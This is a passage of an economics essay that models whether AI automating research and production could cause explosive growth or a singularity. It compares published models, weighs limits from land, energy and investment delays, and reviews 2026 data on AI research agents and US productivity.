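Now suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers, while people still make the goods. Better technology raises output, and the extra output buys more research. With a constant number of workers, output is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)) once equipment has caught up. Putting this into the research equation gives

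growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth explodes if β is less than λ/(1−α), which is 1.5 when λ is 1 and α is one third. If β is 1, the growth rate rises with the square root of technology, A, and growth ends in a singularity. If β is 3.1, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by two thirds.

The mild slowdown in Philippon's additive model therefore leads to explosive growth here, but the steeper slowdown that Bloom and colleagues estimate does not. The result for a β of 1 deserves little weight because research effort almost certainly grew in the past.

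An explosion could also be a long way off. Starting from 1% growth, a β of 1 produces a singularity after 200 years, or later if equipment lags behind technology. If the loop begins with a tenfold jump in growth, the singularity comes after 20 years. With a β of 3.1 and the same jump, the feedback from output to research roughly doubles the jump's effect, but growth still falls back to 1%. That takes 56 years with the feedback and 29 without it, by which time technology is 4.2 times as advanced with the feedback and 2.1 times without it.

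Changing λ makes less difference than one might expect. Past data mainly reveal the ratio λ/β, the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Call this ratio r. Bloom and colleagues' figures put it at about 0.32. If λ is really one half, the same data imply a β of about 1.55, and the threshold falls to 0.75. In terms of r, the condition for an explosion is

r > 1 − α

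so r would have to exceed two thirds, about twice the estimate.

Cheaper computing can still bring very fast growth without an explosion. With a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1, technology growth approaches about 17% a year if the price of computing keeps halving every 2.5 years and research spending rises with output. Output growth then approaches 26% a year, not far below Davidson's threshold. This again requires AI to do all of the research.

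### When machines also make the goods

If machines can replace people in production as well, output no longer depends on the number of workers:

Y = A · K

growth rate of K = saving rate · A − depreciation rate

A is now the output that a dollar of equipment produces in a year. Suppose the economy saves 25% of its output and 5% of its equipment wears out each year. Output growth is the growth of equipment plus the growth of A.

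The table shows what happens if A starts at 0.3 and rises by a constant 0.003 a year, as in additive growth.

| Years | A | Growth of A | Growth of equipment | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.3% | 17.5% | 17.8% |

The growth rate of technology falls exactly as the additive model predicts, yet output growth triples in the first century, because how fast machines can build more machines depends on the level of technology, A, rather than its growth rate. When production needs people, better technology raises output but cannot produce more workers.

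The acceleration in the table is slow and does not lead to a singularity. A β of 3.1 would make it even slower, because A would then take 244 years to double if research effort stayed constant.

If the economy also spends a fixed share of its output on AI research, growth explodes whatever the value of β. Output can't keep growing at a steady rate, because research effort would then grow at the same rate and technology would keep advancing. Each advance would make equipment accumulate faster, which would raise output growth.

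β still affects how quickly growth accelerates. As the feedback takes over, the growth rate of output becomes proportional to Y^(λ/(1+β)). With λ at 1, each doubling of output raises growth by 41% if β is 1, and by 18% if β is 3.1. The exponents are 0.5 and 0.24, compared with the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from the history of world output. If growth had already reached 10% and followed this rule, it would take another 13 years to reach 30% with a β of 1, and 27 years with a β of 3.1.

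### Why published forecasts differ

Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition that covers both of these loops. Let d measure the returns to all the inputs that an economy can buy more of, so that doubling them multiplies output by 2^d if technology stays the same. When only equipment can grow, d equals the capital share, about one third. When machines replace all labour, d is 1. Growth explodes if

r + d > 1

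With r at 0.32, d has to be greater than 0.68 for growth to explode. They also give a simpler test, in which growth explodes whenever r exceeds 0.5 and d is 1. The estimate of 0.32 fails that test, but this is not evidence against an explosion, because the test allows for the worst case, in which ideas and other inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. In their main model, ideas multiply the output of everything else, so only the weaker condition, that d is greater than 0.68, has to hold.

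Their argument is convincing on this point. A higher estimate of β hardly changes the result, since even a β of 3.9 raises the required d only to 0.74. Returns to scale in today's economies appear well above that. For example, if land and minerals, which nobody can produce, earned 10% of income, d would be about 0.9.

However, growth can still be slow past the threshold. The table shows the results of their formula with a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1.

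| d | Effect of doubling output on its growth rate | Rise in output needed for growth to go from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises by 18% | 90-fold |
| 0.9 | rises by 13% | about 420-fold |
| 0.7 | rises by 1.5% | more than 10^21-fold |

When d is 0.7, the model has a mathematical singularity, but output would reach physical limits long before growth had changed much.

Jones and Tonetti reach much lower forecasts, but they set β at 3, almost the same value, so the two papers roughly agree about how hard research gets. Jones and Tonetti project automation from its past pace, so people remain a bottleneck for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly ask what happens once AI can replace people in nearly all work. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines eventually do every task.

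The disagreement is thus mainly about how long automation will take. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, partly because they expect the hardest tasks to need at most about ten billion times as much computing power as AI needs to have its first noticeable economic effects. If automation eventually raises output 10,000-fold, growth averages 30% a year over 35 years but only 12% over 80. Weak links would also delay much of the growth until near the end, when the last human tasks are automated. The estimate of the computing gap is much less reliable than the algebra, since nobody knows what it would take to automate the last physical tasks.

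They also show that growth could reach 30% without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. In this model, the economy invests in machines and in AI systems that do the work of people:

growth rate = 1,262 · saving rate / (cost per AI worker in dollars)^0.7

If enough computing to match one human brain costs $15,000, a saving rate of 20% gives growth of 30% a year. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, which is within the range of the cited estimates, growth is only 6%. The formula also leaves out depreciation and the cost of robots. If computers lost 30% of their value each year, the same 30% growth would require a saving rate of 40%. The model is a useful reminder that copying workers can substitute for inventing things, but its result depends heavily on the price of computing, which is uncertain.

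### AI that improves its own software

AI might also speed up its own development before it has much effect on the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study feedback of this kind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out its simplest form. Let A now stand for how efficiently AI uses computing power, and C for the amount of computing power devoted to research. If AI does all the work, research effort is C · A, and so

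growth rate of A = constant · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

With C fixed, growth explodes if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. This requires no extra output or equipment, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers.

The economy-wide r of 0.32 fails this test, but it may be a poor guide to r for AI software. For transistors on a chip, β was only about 0.2, which would pass easily if λ were 1. The value for AI software could be above or below the threshold.

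In one calibration by Davidson and his co-authors, a singularity arrives in about six years. In the simple equation, the time to a singularity is 1/((λ−β) · g), where g is the initial growth rate of efficiency, so the date is sensitive to the difference between λ and β. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that efficiency in computer vision doubles every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a singularity in six years requires λ to exceed β by about 0.2 to 0.3. If the difference is 0.1, the singularity takes 11 to 19 years, and if β exceeds λ, it never happens. Existing estimates of λ and β are too rough to distinguish these cases.

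Bottlenecks do not rule out a singularity in their model, but experiments could be a hard bottleneck to overcome, since they use computing power that better software does not automatically provide. If AI labour and experiments each account for half of research spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1/2, even unlimited AI labour would only double research effort. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

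An explosion in this loop would be one of AI capabilities, and not necessarily of GDP.

### The time each cycle takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but someone has to design, train and test an improved AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that forecasters have neglected it. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot become infinite by a definite date, however large the improvements are.

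A singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed first doubles in two years, then the faster computers do the research for the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. If the nth generation instead took 1/n years, the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, even though the generations would become arbitrarily short.

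Even a short minimum cycle time would prevent a singularity. If cycles in Solomonoff's example cannot take less than three months, A reaches 16 after 3.75 years and then doubles every three months. This growth is exponential, but it still multiplies A by 16 every year. Ord's argument is therefore good evidence against a literal singularity but only weak evidence against extremely rapid progress.

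Ord thinks such minimum times are likely. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades, while improving how a model is first trained takes months. Some changes to the software around a model take seconds, but they would probably soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate as AI shortened the cycle, continue at a fast exponential rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and then level off. It could level off well below any ultimate limit on intelligence, for instance because chips or training data were inadequate.

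Ord's analysis also limits what we can learn from recent growth. In the continuous model, the time until A becomes infinite is the sum of the times needed for each small gain, but data cover only the gains made so far. American TFP has risen about threefold since 1947, and a curve that fits this range perfectly could bend either way at higher levels. Whether growth has slowed or accelerated so far therefore doesn't settle whether it will later explode. Ord makes this point about AI capabilities, but the mathematics is the same for GDP.

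He gives the example of growth that rises from 10% to 20% and then 30% in successive months. If that pattern continued, A would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, so growth would not reach a singularity even though it might look like the start of one. Output follows the same kind of path when machines make all the goods and technology improves by constant increments.

Past data are still useful if we assume that the same equation will continue to hold. Ord accepts that increasing returns over some range are evidence for an explosion, and decreasing returns are evidence against one. He also recommends tracking how those returns change and how far the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report it.

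Measuring capabilities poses a further problem because the scale is partly arbitrary. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Whether AI progress is additive or exponential can therefore depend on the index. The choice of index matters less for whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

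### Land, energy and people's choices

Physical limits must stop growth eventually, but they are too distant to prevent a few decades of very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and that buildings and roads cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If each unit of output kept needing as much land and energy as it does now, output could grow 67-fold before land ran out and 1,000-fold before energy did. Growing 30% a year, output would reach those limits in 16 and 26 years. Using both more efficiently would allow more time. However, the earlier example with a β of 3.1 required a 90-fold rise to take growth from 10% to 30%, which is more than the 67-fold rise that land would allow at current efficiency.

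A limit that nobody has identified is harder to rule out. The world's growth rate rose about thirtyfold after farming began, before slow population growth became a bottleneck. From this single case, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth rose another tenfold. They adopt a lower figure after considering specific candidates. One case is very weak evidence, but being unable to think of the next bottleneck is also very weak evidence that there won't be one.

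Building things also takes time. In their model of investment delays,

g² + η · g = η · G

where G is the growth rate without delays, g is the actual rate and 1/η is the average delay in years. A one-year delay lowers growth from 10% to 9.2%, but from 40% to 31%. With a three-year delay, growth of 40% becomes 23%. Delays therefore matter most when growth is fast, and whether they prevent explosive growth depends on how quickly AI can build factories and power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, so 30% would be only twice the highest rate on record. China, however, was copying equipment that already existed elsewhere.

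People may also respond to higher incomes by working less. If real wages rose by 10% a year, a 21-year-old's wage would nearly quadruple by age 35. Many people might then retire or work only a few hours a week, so productivity could grow explosively while output did not.

This objection is strongest while people still make the goods. If hours worked fall by 10% each time labour productivity doubles, the threshold for β drops from 1.5 to about 1.27 in the loop where output pays for research. Hours would have to fall by more than a fifth with each doubling for the threshold to drop below 1, which would rule out an explosion even under additive growth.

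If machines do all the work, shorter hours don't affect growth, but lower saving slows it. With A at 0.6, equipment grows by 10% a year if the economy saves 25% of its output, and by only 1% if it saves 10%. Saving could instead rise, because AI might concentrate income among people who save a lot.

Some people will want a human teacher, priest or musician even if a machine could do the job. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such services as tasks that machines can never take over. Even if these tasks made up a quarter of the economy and the elasticity of substitution were only one third, output could still rise eightfold as workers moved into them, which is enough for about eight years of 30% growth. If they made up 5% of tasks and the elasticity were about 0.7, output could rise more than 30,000-fold. World income per head is also about a sixth of the American level, so output could grow roughly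 sixfold before the world was as rich as the United States is now.

Governments might restrict AI, or firms might not trust it with important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine such objections to the prediction of explosive growth. They give five of them, including regulation and the difficulty of making AI reliable, a 10–33% chance each of preventing it, and the other four a 1–10% chance each. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 9% and 57%. They argue that the objections are correlated, which makes that chance higher. Although their equations favour explosive growth, they put its probability this century at about 50% if AI can do most human work.

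### Measurements in late 2026

AI already does a good deal of research work, but there is little evidence so far of a jump in research results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

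AI labour has grown much faster than any measure of its results. By October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's progress on a general index of capabilities has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only 17% more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's average includes many months before agents were in heavy use, and a point may not represent the same advance at every level. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) cautions that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

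A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives a rough idea of how much coding agents add. Researchers were asked what share of their team's staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. A separate question asked the same about their team's computing power, and the median answer was 30%. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as well as a full team without them, agents add as much as increasing staff by about two thirds.

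If research effort rose by that much across the whole economy, with a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1, technology growth would rise from 1% to 1.7% and return to 1% within 13 years. The answers are hypothetical and come from people whose work suits AI unusually well, so the effect elsewhere is probably smaller for now. But agents are improving quickly, so the figure could soon be out of date.

People still supply most of the central ideas in AI research. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

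*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant overall speed-up of its research in October. The company's internal index had risen about 30% faster since April than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 88% of code changes still needed human work. The company attributed the strong results of its newest model to more investment and computing power.

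At the end of November, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster progress to AI improving its own successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The October report is better evidence because it contains measurements, but it predates the models released in November.

American productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but not fast enough to suggest an explosion. In the first official estimate, output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19. After revisions, growth was 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*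 (2026).

The timing is a reason to doubt that AI explains much of this improvement. The faster average began before firms used today's AI, and growth was higher in 2024 than in the past year, when AI agents became far more capable. Luck had already questioned the boom because TFP had barely risen. But early spending on a new technology can hide its benefits, so AI may still have had an effect.

Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling long before AI agents existed.
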